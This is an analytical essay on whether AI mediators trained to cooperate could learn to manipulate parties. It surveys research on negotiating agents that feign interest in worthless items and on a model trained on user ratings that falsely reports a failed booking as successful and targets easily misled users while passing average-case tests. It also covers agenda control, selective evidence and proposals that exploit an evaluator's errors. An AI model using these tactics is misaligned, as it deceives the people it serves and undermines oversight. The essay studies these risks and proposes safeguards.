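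The other two models mainly learned to finish the game. With training, the share of games with people that ended in a deal rose from 13% to 77% in the semi-competitive version and from 33% to 64% in the cooperative one. When those semi-competitive games ended in a deal, scores were no better than before training. The model doesn't seem to have learned much about bargaining tactics from either reward.

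The two rewards did produce different habits, however. Conversations became shorter under the semi-competitive reward and longer under the cooperative one, and the cooperative models often disclosed exactly what each item was worth to them. A model would have to unlearn this habit before it could bargain well for itself. But it would also have practised using a partner's values to choose a deal, which a selfish bargainer needs to do. Liao and colleagues didn't train a model under one reward and test it under another, so their results can't show which effect would be larger.

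### Feigning interest

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) introduced the original game in *Deal or No Deal?* and found that agents rewarded for their own points could learn to deceive. They first trained small neural networks to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then trained one network to raise its own score against a fixed copy of the imitator. They also added a planner that considered ten possible messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the highest average score. The planner searches for the largest u(p, r(p)), where the proposal p is a message and the response r(p) is the rest of the conversation.

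The agent with both additions scored 4.6 on average against people, almost the same as the imitator's 4.7. But its human partners scored 4.2, compared with 5.8 against the imitator. It got better terms when there was a deal, but people walked away more often, and 57% of its games ended in a deal, down from 77% for the imitator.

In one game, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and four books and a ball were worth nothing. The agent asked for everything except the ball. When its partner objected, it gave up the books as if conceding something and kept both hats. It scored 10 and its partner scored 6. Lewis and colleagues found many such cases, although nobody had programmed the agents to deceive.

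The selfish reward may not be the only cause. In this game, the deal was also the best one for the two players together, with a total of 16 and a product of 60. If they had taken one hat each, the agent would have scored 5 and its partner 8, for a total of 13 and a product of 40. A planner that maximized total welfare or the Nash product could therefore learn the same trick if its partner held out for a hat. Liao and colleagues paid the people in their cooperative games according to the joint score, so those people had no reason to hold out. Parties to a real dispute care about their own shares, so a mediator that trains with them would gain more from learning to overcome resistance.

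A language model may not need training to use adversarial tactics. In a 2023 hackathon project, *Emergent Deception from Semi-Cooperative Negotiations*, Elias, Liu and Wang found examples of GPT-4 feigning interest in worthless items without negotiation training or any instruction to deceive. Liao and colleagues, by contrast, found that semi-competitive training cut false or inconsistent messages from 27% to 6%. However, their count includes mistakes as well as lies, and it might not include requests for worthless items.

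### Planners that set the rules

Two projects from 2022 trained planners to set rules for groups. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) simulated an economy in which workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Each worker learns by trial and error to get the most from its after-tax income for the least labour. A planner sets the tax rates each year, and the workers share the revenue equally. The researchers rewarded the planner for either the workers' average utility, weighted towards those who earned less, or equality multiplied by productivity.

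The planner learns how workers respond to its taxes by training alongside them as they adapt, and has no separate model of them. To keep training stable, the researchers let the workers adapt to random taxes before the planner started learning. The planner can see trades but not how skilled each worker is.

In a simple economy where the best tax is known, the planner found almost the same tax. In the larger simulation with four workers, it raised the first measure of welfare by 8% and the second by 12%, compared with a leading formula by economist Emmanuel Saez. It did so even though high earners learned to move income between years to pay less tax.

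In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, a planner rewarded for welfare learned how workers respond to having their income taxed. That knowledge would also help a planner that kept the revenue for itself. The workers had practised responding to random taxes, some of them presumably terrible, whereas a mediator that has seen only reasonable proposals might be bad at setting traps. Someone could use the same simulation to train a planner to extract as much as possible, though Zheng and colleagues didn't test this.

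A good score in the simulation also doesn't guarantee that a tax would help real people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking depends on how designers define welfare and on people responding only in the modelled ways. For example, the simulated workers couldn't hide their income.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to win votes. In their game, four players choose how many of their coins to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60%, and the planner decides how to divide it. One player gets 10 coins a round, and the other three get equal amounts, between 2 and 10 each. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had contributed in earlier games. They assumed these simulated players would tend to vote for whichever scheme paid them more relative to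 their starting coins.

Real players then tried the planner's scheme and a rival for ten rounds each before voting. The planner won 66% of votes against equal division and 61% against paying people in proportion to what they contributed. It won 54.5% against a scheme that rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they contributed, and 62% against human referees, who earned £2 for each vote.

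The planner's results depended on the simulated players it trained with. The researchers trained another planner with simulated players who maximized their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this planner gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, and the richest stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Players preferred the planner that had learned from human behaviour, 57% to 43%. This supports the claim that even a planner with a cooperative objective needs an accurate model of how people respond.

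The winning scheme also penalised players who contributed less than about half their coins, by returning almost nothing to them. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of such planners, treats penalties as a normal way to get selfish people to cooperate. But this planner couldn't target a particular person over time, because the researchers gave it no memory and made it ignore which player was which. They warn that a planner trained to win votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense.

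### Why approval is a weaker guarantee than welfare

Votes were a fairly good guide to welfare in that experiment because the players had already earned money under both schemes. By contrast, people often rate an AI's answer before they know how it will turn out.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played users and rated its replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Over several rounds, the researchers trained the model towards replies that these simulated users liked and away from those they disliked.

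In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea.

In another task, people asked for support with problems such as drug use. Some users gave the model good ratings when it encouraged the harmful habit, and others when it gave sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage their habit, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. A mediator could likewise treat most parties well, and pass tests based on average behaviour, while exploiting the few who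 are easiest to mislead.

Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. In the booking task, using another model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to talk people out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

All the users were simulated, and the models are now old, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real products. But Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human ratings can teach a model to mislead the people who rate it.

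Approval is a weaker guarantee than welfare because it also rises when people wrongly believe they have gained. In the contract game, B signs the draft with the hidden fee thinking it will get 5, but it really gets 2. A gets 8, which is 6 above its fallback. If the reward multiplies the gains the parties believe they have made, the draft with the hidden fee scores 6 × 5 = 30 and the plain draft scores 4 × 4 = 16. If the reward multiplies their actual gains, the draft with the hidden fee scores 6 × 2 = 12, which is less than the plain draft's 16. The mediator therefore learns to hide the fee if it is trained on approval, but not if it is trained on welfare.

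A welfare reward is hard to calculate because it depends on what the parties gained. Designers of a simulation can define everyone's utility, but after a real dispute, even the parties may not know for months whether the deal was good. A likely substitute is a language model's assessment of how far the mediation has progressed. *ProMediConv* (2026) uses this reward to train a mediator for legal disputes, which practises on parties played by other language models. The system averages several assessments to make the reward less random, but averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the judging model makes every time.

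Developers can sometimes fix the resulting behaviour with better instructions, as Bergen and Kraus did when their mediator affirmed people too often. But if later training still rewards flattery, the problem may return. Asking the parties to rate a deal again six months later would make the reward reflect their welfare more closely, but it would also make training much slower.

### Are conciliatory models unable to compete?

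General-purpose language models are heavily trained to be helpful, and some are poor at bargaining in their own interest. In March 2026, Qian and colleagues published a chip-trading experiment in which 216 people played, and groups of language models were then given the same starting positions. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money.

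In the medium-difficulty version, groups of GPT-4o achieved 62% of the best possible total gain and groups of people achieved 59%. Groups of Bayesian agents, the programs that track what others might value, achieved between 74% and 80% across the three versions. Their higher total came from finding more worthwhile trades. The Bayesian agents also bargained harder, but each type played only against its own kind, so this doesn't show that they would exploit a conciliatory model. The study is recent, but the language models it tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are from 2024.

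Qian and colleagues warn that tougher opponents could exploit models that concede so readily. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* provides some evidence for this. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues tested nine versions of language models and found that a rigid, tough strategy exposed consistent weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models.

A model that concedes may lack competitive skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. Across 38 standard games, 25 models competed and coordinated similarly well, but they cooperated at rates ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Google models cooperated until punishment became impossible and then defected, much as the Learned Deviator did in Diplomacy.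 A high rate of cooperation is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks competitive skill.

Bargaining in words may be different. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, play buyers and sellers of cheap goods. When only one side knew the other's price limit, the informed side was usually misleading, with an average honesty rating of 1.0 to 1.3 out of 4, but it didn't profit from this. When Claude Opus 4.7 played both roles and only the seller knew both limits, the buyer got 69% of the gains and the seller 28%. The uninformed side made more extreme opening offers, and the informed side conceded more. These models tended to deceive but had little skill at exploiting their extra information.

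### What selfish training adds

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on its own bargaining profit. It made better deals and became less honest. When they trained the buyer and the seller together, the outcome favoured the seller, and the two gained less in total than untrained agents did.

Two other experiments from 2026 found that training on profit adds considerable skill. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, 2026) trained a seller that learned to set high opening prices as a reference point and to probe for the buyers who would pay most. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-sized model that bargained naively at first and later learned to persuade. It came to earn more than twice as much as leading models such as GPT-5.4, including against counterparts it hadn't met in training.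 We would expect a smaller improvement if general training had already given language models the full adversarial skill. Still, the training needed only a mid-sized model and a reward for profit.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing a conversion from cooperation to competition in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They took language models that tended to cooperate and trained each model on its own reward in three games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players discuss how to divide coins. The models became greedy in all three games and could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a more advanced model that cooperated too readily. Their cooperative habits were easy to train away, but those habits came from general training on human text and human preferences, and the models could have picked up competitive skills from the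 same text.

Piche and colleagues also tried a training method called Advantage Alignment, which reinforces actions that help the other player when the agent has recently been doing well, and actions that hurt the other player when the agent has been doing badly. The resulting agents cooperated but punished greed, and a selfish agent that trained against one of them learned to cooperate too. Some adversarial skill therefore seems to help a player protect cooperation. A mediator needs it less because it has no share of its own to defend.

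There is also some evidence that cooperative and competitive skills are partly separate. *MARSHAL* (2025) compares a model trained on both competitive and cooperative games with one trained only on competitive games. The two did about equally well when groups of agents solved reasoning problems by debating, but the model without cooperative training did significantly worse when the agents worked together. If competitive training leaves out some cooperative skill, cooperative training might also leave out some competitive skill, but the experiment didn't test this and didn't involve bargaining.

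### The missing transfer test

None of these experiments measures how quickly a mediator trained only to cooperate would learn to compete. To find out, researchers could train a mediator on the parties' actual shared gains, then switch its reward to one party's share and count how many practice disputes it needs to become a good adversary.

The count would need to be compared with that of a copy of the same model without cooperative training. Suppose that copy has to train on 5,000 disputes before it gets 90% as much for its side as a specialist adversary does. If the mediator needs only 500, cooperative training has already taught it most of the adversarial skill. If it also needs 5,000, cooperative training hasn't helped, and if it needs 8,000, habits such as revealing private information are slowing its learning.

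A second comparison should use a model that has learned only to follow the rules and complete a deal, since that was most of what GPT-3.5 learned under either reward. If this model also needs about 500 disputes, the mediator's advantage comes from knowing the procedure rather than how to influence people. The researchers should also repeat the test with small networks never trained on human text, because a language model may have learned to manipulate people before its cooperative training begins.

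The mediator in *ProMediConv* would be a convenient starting point because its planner is a separate model that developers can train on its own, and its parties are already simulated. Researchers could replace the judge's score first with the parties' shared gains and then with one side's gains.

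## What can proposals alone do to the parties?

Until someone runs that test, designers have to assume that a mediator may be good at outmanoeuvring people. Under a propose-only rule, parties who judge offers correctly never end up below their fallbacks, because they can refuse any offer that would leave them worse off. But the mediator still decides which deals the parties consider, and in what order. It may also decide what they learn about each deal, and if it compares thousands of drafts, it can pick the one they are most likely to misjudge.

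### Control of the agenda

The simplest way to control an agenda is to make one offer and allow no other. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies officials, such as school superintendents, who propose a budget to local voters. If the voters reject it, spending falls back to a level set by law. The official wants the largest budget that will pass.

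Suppose the median voter wants to spend 100, and voters dislike overspending as much as underspending. If rejecting the official's proposal means spending 80, the official can get 120, because 120 is no further from 100 than 80 is. If rejection means spending 50, the official can get 150, and if it means closing the schools and spending nothing, the official can get 200. Voters can therefore be better off when officials may spend some money without asking them. For example, if the law allowed officials to spend 100 whatever the vote, no larger budget would pass.

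In Oregon at the time, a school district's fallback budget depended on its 1916 spending, plus 6% a year. In this model, a district that was frugal in 1916 could approve larger budgets decades later. A mediator that makes A and B one final offer has the same kind of power over B, whose fallback is 0. A court could weaken that power by setting reasonable default terms for when talks fail.

A mediator for a larger group may not need everyone's consent. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three partners decide by majority vote and rank four plans as follows.

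| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Current plan | Plan 2 | Plan 1 |
| Second | Plan 3 | Plan 1 | Current plan |
| Third | Plan 2 | Current plan | Plan 3 |
| Worst | Plan 1 | Plan 3 | Plan 2 |

The mediator first proposes replacing the current plan with Plan 1, and Partners 2 and 3 vote for it. The mediator then proposes Plan 2, which Partners 1 and 2 prefer to Plan 1. Finally, it proposes Plan 3, which Partners 1 and 3 prefer to Plan 2. The partners end up with Plan 3, although all three prefer the plan they started with.

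*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that such paths are common when a decision has several dimensions. If voters consider only the current choice, whoever orders the proposals can lead them to almost any outcome. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended this result to nearly all preferences and noted that the path can end at an outcome that is worse for everyone than another available one.

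Ali and colleagues prove that foresight often doesn't help the partners, even though it might be expected to make them reject Plan 1. In their model, the mediator chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote, and everyone knows how many rounds remain. Suppose the mediator likes Plan 3 best, then Plan 2, then Plan 1. With one round left, it proposes its favorite of the plans that would win, which moves the group one step along the path. With two rounds left, it can move the group two steps.

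In the first of three rounds, the partners therefore know that rejecting Plan 1 will lead to Plan 2, and accepting it will lead to Plan 3. Partners 1 and 3 prefer Plan 3 to Plan 2, so they accept Plan 1, even though Partner 1 likes Plan 1 least. All three would do better if they agreed to reject every proposal, but in the last round Partners 2 and 3 would gain by breaking that agreement and adopting Plan 1. Ali and colleagues leave open how far voting blocs could protect people.

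Given enough rounds, the mediator gets its favourite outcome if every other outcome has an alternative that both the mediator and a majority prefer. In standard models, this condition holds for any division of money and almost always for decisions with three or more dimensions. For example, suppose three partners hold 3 each, and the mediator wants all 9 for its operator. In each round, it can propose taking one partner's share and win the votes of the other two with a token payment to each.

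Requiring more votes slows this down. When a group divides money and a proposal needs q votes out of n, the mediator needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, to leave the group with nothing. A group of nine that requires six votes can lose everything in three rounds, and one that requires eight votes can lose everything in nine. Under a unanimity rule, n − q is zero and the result no longer applies. Each change has to suit everyone, so nobody ends up worse off than at the start. Partner 1 can veto Plan 1, and the three partners keep their current plan because no other plan is better for all of them.

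A and B have this protection because both must sign, but the Habermas Machine's groups lacked it because they voted. In a large group, however, requiring unanimity lets one member block a change that everyone else badly needs.

Deadlines also matter. If the partners could reopen the question indefinitely, the mediator would get no further than Plan 1, because Partners 2 and 3 would refuse Plan 2, knowing that Plan 3 would follow. Ali and colleagues conclude that an agenda setter may gain by inventing a deadline. It may also gain by adding issues, since a single issue leaves less room to move voters through a cycle of proposals. This is a problem for mediation because adding an issue, such as the brand name, is often how both sides gain.

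In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller are more optimistic. They argue that majority voting tends to pull outcomes towards the centre of the range of opinion, so plausible agendas will probably end there. That is reassuring if an ordinary committee chair sets the agenda, but less so if the agenda is set by a planner that can search a vast number of agendas for one that ends elsewhere.

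### Control of information

A mediator can also influence which deals the parties accept by choosing what they find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this can work even when everything the mediator tells them is true and they know its motives.

In their example, a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the full results. Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases.

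The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. The best one for the prosecutor gives these results for 100 defendants:

| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the evidence points to guilt, the defendant is guilty half the time. That is just enough for the judge to convict, so the conviction rate is 60%. The judge knows all this and still can't do better, given the evidence. But the investigation hasn't helped the judge, because it leads to the right verdict for 70 of every 100 defendants (30 guilty and 40 innocent), the same number as acquitting everyone.

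A mediator that knows more than the parties can do the same. Suppose B can accept a settlement of 4 or go to court, where a strong case brings 8 and a weak one brings nothing. B knows that 70% of such cases are strong, so going to court is worth 5.6 on average, and B refuses to settle. The mediator is scored on getting settlements. It chooses which documents and precedents to review, then honestly reports what it finds. It picks a review that makes all the weak cases and three sevenths of the strong ones look weak.

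After an unfavourable review, B's case has an even chance of being strong. Going to court is then worth 4 to B, the same as the settlement, so a slightly better offer is enough to make B accept. B now settles 60% of the time instead of never. In half of those settlements, B gives up a claim worth 8.

With the selective review, B still gets 5.6 on average, the same as if the mediator had kept quiet, so B gains nothing from the mediator's knowledge. A full review would have raised B's average to 6.8, because B would have settled only the weak cases.

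This limit on the damage depends on B knowing how the mediator chose its evidence. If the mediator picks a review that makes every case look weak, and B takes the result at face value, B always settles and gets 4. Parties who can't tell how an AI selected its evidence may be closer to B's position here than to the judge's.

Persuasion of this kind works when the receiver wouldn't otherwise do what the sender wants, and still wouldn't after a slight change in belief. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* reports strong support for the theory from an experiment with people, in which senders chose noisy evidence and receivers followed their suggestions.

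### The best-looking of 1,000 proposals

A mediator that uses an approval model can mislead the parties without trying to control the agenda or the evidence. Suppose it writes 1,000 proposals that the parties would like equally, and its approval model makes an independent, normally distributed error on each. The highest-scoring proposal is then the one whose approval the model overestimates most.

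An error of size x is the largest of 1,000 if the other 999 are all smaller, which has probability Φ(x)^999, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. The average largest error is therefore 1,000 times the integral of xφ(x)Φ(x)^999, where φ is the normal curve. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general formula, which here comes to about 3.2 standard deviations. If a standard deviation is half a point and every proposal deserves 7 out of 10, the winner scores about 8.6.

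Decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse. The wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* gives their simplest example, in which the best-looking of three equal options is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations. The overestimate rises to about 1.5 for ten options and 4.9 for a million.

If all the proposals are equally good, overrating them doesn't make the choice worse. But if the approval model makes larger errors on bad proposals, overrating can lead the mediator to choose a bad one. Suppose 900 of the drafts are plain, deserve a score of 7, and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 100 use unusual wording, deserve only 4, and have errors with a standard deviation of 2. A mediator that compares all 1,000 picks an unusual draft about two thirds of the time. If it compares nine plain drafts and one unusual one, it picks the unusual one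 only about 3% of the time.

### Turner's argument and the reply

Turner and Baker (2022) argue in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that designers should avoid this kind of planner altogether. They consider systems in which an "actor" looks for the plan that a "grader" will rate highest. Such an actor looks for any plan that earns a high grade, including plans that the grader overrates.

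They illustrate this with two children. One wants to work hard at school, and the other wants to carry out whatever plan his mother would rate highest. They behave alike until the second child gets smart enough to notice that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans higher if they involve the gym. He then starts to work less and spend more time in the gym. The first child may also make mistakes, but he has no reason to look for mistakes in his mother's ratings.

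Turner and Baker don't think a better grader would solve the problem. Judging a plan may not be easier than producing one when the plan's author knows how the judge thinks and is trying to exploit the judge's mistakes. Choosing at random among plans that pass a high threshold may not help either, because many of those plans could be bad. Smith and Winkler suggest distrusting very high estimates, especially from unreliable sources. A mediator could reject the unusual drafts above this way, but only if it could identify which drafts its approval model tends to get wrong.

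The argument applies to propose-only mediators too. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner (2022) expects little trouble when a system has only a few possible actions. But if the actions include three-paragraph English texts, Turner thinks a smart system will find some that seriously mislead its evaluator. Many proposals are at least that long.

Critics reply that useful planning needs search, which means generating options and picking the best. They argue that nobody has a safe substitute that works as well, so other developers will use search even if careful ones don't. They conclude that researchers should look for scores that are safe to maximize.

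A simple calculation partly supports this reply. Suppose the proposals' true quality varies as much as the approval model's errors do. The top-scoring proposal out of 1,000 is then overrated by about 2.3 standard deviations, but it is also 2.3 standard deviations better than the average proposal. The top-scoring proposal out of ten is only 1.1 better. This fits a pattern in Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, where overrating shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Searching through more proposals therefore helps if the errors are similar for good and bad proposals, but hurts if the worst proposals have the largest errors.

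Turner doesn't oppose all planning. He and Baker expect someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the best to make only modest mistakes, since that person isn't searching for the highest possible rating. The remaining disagreement is about how far a planner can search before its evaluator's mistakes outweigh the benefits. For a mediator, that depends on what it searches through. In the split of 10, it can calculate each party's gain from the terms, so trying every split is harmless if it knows the fallbacks. Trying a million ways to word the offer is riskier, because the mediator has only the approval model to tell a clear explanation from a seductive one.

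### Remedies

Some safeguards keep the mediator's role limited to proposing but make its proposals less powerful. None of them works against every kind of influence.

| | Control of the agenda | Control of information | Selection of overrated proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival proposers | Reduce it | Reduce it if they can examine each other's proposals | May make it worse |
| Disclosure | Reduces it if it includes the alternatives | Reduces it if it includes the evidence | Helps a little |
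| Cooling-off period | Reduces it if the parties can return to where they started | Helps only if new evidence emerges | Reduces it if the appeal fades |
| Independent advice | Helps a little | Reduces it | Reduces it if the mediator can't optimize against the adviser |
| Limits on search | Reduce it only if they limit rounds of proposals | Help a little | Reduce it |

Rival proposers mainly weaken the take-it-or-leave-it offer. If a second mediator can propose (6, 4), B can refuse (9.9, 0.1) without giving up on a deal. Rივals' effect on how much the parties learn is less certain. In a theoretical paper also called *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) give an example in which competition makes people less informed. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and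 the rest buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well.

If neither company lets customers find out whether its drug suits them, each sells to 25% of them. If both do, each sells to 34%. But if only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, so neither does. If each company can also test the other's drug, customers will find out about both, since each company wants to reveal when its rival's drug doesn't suit someone. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that if each rival could reveal on its own as much as all of them together, competition can't leave people less informed than collusion would, whatever the rivals want. Rival mediators should therefore be able to examine each other's proposals.

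Other results are more favourable. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), senders reveal more about their own proposals as the number of rivals grows, and in the limit they reveal everything. Wu and Ye also found that two competing senders revealed more in total than one did. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) suggests how parties could use competition. Senders commit to what they will reveal, and the receiver then chooses one to deal with. If the senders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences, the receiver gets the whole benefit of the information, so B would get 6.8 instead of 5.6.

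These models assume that people can absorb any amount of information without effort, so they don't account for a rival AI that buries an inconvenient fact in hundreds of pages. Competition could also make overrating worse. If ten mediators each generate 1,000 drafts, the parties have 10,000 to choose from. If the drafts are equally good and the parties choose the one with the highest predicted approval, its average overrating is almost 3.9 standard deviations, up from 3.2 with one mediator.

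Disclosure has to cover the right things. If B knows how the mediator chose its review, B won't take a biased result at face value, but the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example knew the prosecutor's method and still learned nothing useful. B also needs the underlying documents, or the right to ask for a different review. To weaken its control of the agenda, the mediator could show the other deals it considered, though this may reveal the parties' fallbacks. It could also publish its list of proposals before the first vote. If the partners look ahead, it could then get no further than Plan 2. If the mediator disclosed how many drafts it compared, the parties could better judge how much to discount a high score.

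A cooling-off period gives people time to notice a hidden fee or recover from a persuasive conversation. None of the models above includes one, so the argument for it depends on how people make mistakes. It does little for B in the court example, because B won't learn that the case is strong by thinking about the same selective review for another week. But it could help the three partners if it ended with a vote on whether to return to the current plan. All three would reject Plan 3, and the mediator could get no further than Plan 1, the only plan that a majority prefers to the current one. The partners would lose this protection if the mediator could start a new series of proposals afterwards.

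Independent advice helps most when the mediator controls the evidence. An adviser who could tell B for certain whether the case was strong would be worth up to 1.2 to B, the difference between 6.8 and 5.6. The adviser need not be neutral. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite work by Dewatripont and Tirole in which two advocates with opposing interests serve a decision-maker better than one unbiased investigator, at least when gathering evidence takes effort. A and B might therefore do better with separate advisers than with a shared one. Advice helps less when the mediator controls the agenda, because an adviser can tell B that (6, 4) would be fair but can't make the mediator propose it.

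An adviser can also catch overrated proposals, as long as the mediator doesn't learn to get past the adviser. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model if its objective is to maximize the helper's output. The same seems true of a human adviser. Suppose B's lawyer approves 5% of bad drafts. If the mediator submits 20 different bad drafts, the lawyer has a 64% chance of approving at least one. The parties should limit resubmissions and keep the lawyer's verdicts out of the mediator's training, so that it doesn't learn what the lawyer tends to miss.

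Limiting the search for high-scoring drafts directly reduces overrating. One option is to choose at random from the best-scoring tenth of the drafts instead of taking the top one. With 1,000 equally good drafts, this cuts the average overrating from 3.2 standard deviations to about 1.8. Turner and Baker object that such methods depend on where the drafts come from, since a random choice among bad plans is still bad. This problem is easier to address for AI mediators than for most systems, because designers can start from agreements that human mediators wrote and that the parties still endorsed a year later.

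Limiting the number of drafts does little to reduce the other kinds of influence. The prosecutor can find the best investigation with a few lines of algebra. The mediator needs only three proposals to lead the partners to Plan 3, though with a single round it would have to stop at Plan 1. Limits on search also make good deals harder to find. Designers should therefore apply them mainly to wording and timing, and let the mediator search freely through terms whose value the parties can check.

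## Can an AI mediate without planning over its effect on people?

A mediator with limits on its search can still predict how people will react to what it writes. Some researchers would go further and build an AI that has no detailed models of people, or one that has them but decides as if its actions couldn't change what people do. Either approach would make a mediator safer but might also stop it from doing its job.

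### The behaviorist genie

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that may not model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. A behaviorist genie could be extremely good with materials and machines but would know too little about its programmers to manipulate them. The restriction would also keep it from simulating people in enough detail for the simulations to suffer, from reasoning about distant superintelligences, and from easily improving itself.

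The entry considers two ways to build such an AI. A cleanly designed AI could detect when a problem was becoming one about minds and switch to an approved model. Or engineers could use only algorithms they understand, prevent the AI from modifying itself, and give it little ability to model humans.

The clean design needs a reliable way to recognize every attempt to model a human or anything humans even partly affect, which would seem to include house prices, traffic and most contracts. The design also needs a test that certifies that a computation doesn't amount to a person. The test must have no loopholes but still pass enough harmless computations for the AI to work, and the AI must keep these restrictions when it modifies itself. In the simpler design, people could approve each new subject before the AI models it, but they would struggle to keep up if it proposed one every second.

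The approved model for a mediator could simply assume that each party has a fallback, reads every word, and accepts any deal that leaves it better off. That is enough to find the (6, 4) deal. If someone changed the score to A's share, this model would also protect B from the hidden fee, because a planner using it would treat B as a careful reader and send the plain draft. But the planner would still propose (9.9, 0.1) in the split of 10, because the model includes B's fallback. The restriction therefore protects people who make mistakes, but not people with weak fallbacks.

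Such a mediator would also misunderstand anyone who didn't fit the model. If B refused (6, 4) out of anger, the mediator could only conclude that B's fallback was above 4. If it guessed that the fallback was 5, it would next propose (3.5, 6.5), which rewards B for being angry or pretending to be.

A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that people would accept such a "massive efficacy hit" for safety. The commenter argues that they would do so only if every other reasonable way to control AI had failed and either the world had become very well coordinated or one careful group had taken it over. The commenter also doubts that the restriction helps much, because an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble anyway.

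The first objection seems weaker for mediation, because A and B choose their mediator together, and either can insist on one that knows little about people. But a mediator that understands anger will settle more disputes, so most clients may prefer it.

### An agent that ignores its influence

In 2021, Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed an agent that can model people in detail but ignores its influence on them when choosing how to act. They wanted to prevent deception. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* explains that deception is hard to define precisely, so they looked for a broader restriction that would rule it out along with some harmless behaviour.

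LCDT stands for "lonely causal decision theory". Ordinary causal decision theory recommends the action whose effects are best on average. An LCDT agent adds a step before it compares the effects:

1. It starts with a causal diagram of the situation, in which arrows run from causes to effects and labels mark every decision that an agent makes.
2. It follows each path from its own choice to someone else's decision, or to a later decision of its own, and deletes the last arrow on that path.
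3. It replaces each of those decisions with a fixed expectation. To calculate this, it averages the other agent's likely responses over its prior beliefs about what it will do itself.
4. It picks the action with the best effects in the edited diagram.

The agent edits the diagram only while it is deciding, so it can still learn how people really respond.

Suppose B is angry with A and will probably refuse anything less than half. A mediator predicts that B will accept (6, 4) with probability 0.1 and (5, 5) with probability 0.8. If it first sends a series of messages that make B care less about an equal split, it predicts that B will accept (6, 4) with probability 0.9. A would accept any of these offers. An ordinary planner multiplies each deal's Nash product by its chance of acceptance and gets 1.6, 12 and 14.4, so it sends the messages and then proposes (6, 4).

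An LCDT mediator that gives its three options equal prior weight expects B to accept with probability 0.6 whichever it chooses. It therefore compares the deals only by how good they are, scoring (6, 4) at 9.6, with or without the messages, and (5, 5) at 9. It has no reason to try to influence B's feelings, but it also has no reason to prefer the deal that B would probably accept.

If the parties accept everything above their fallbacks, this limitation hardly matters, because (6, 4) is then the right proposal. The same limitation would make the agent a poor adversary. If it were scored on A's share, it would demand all 10 for A, since it expects that offer to be as likely to be accepted as any other, and B would refuse. If it wanted the three partners to adopt Plan 3, it would propose Plan 3 at once and lose the vote. But an operator could correct the first failure by requiring every offer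 to leave B 0.1 above its fallback. The agent would then propose (9.9, 0.1).

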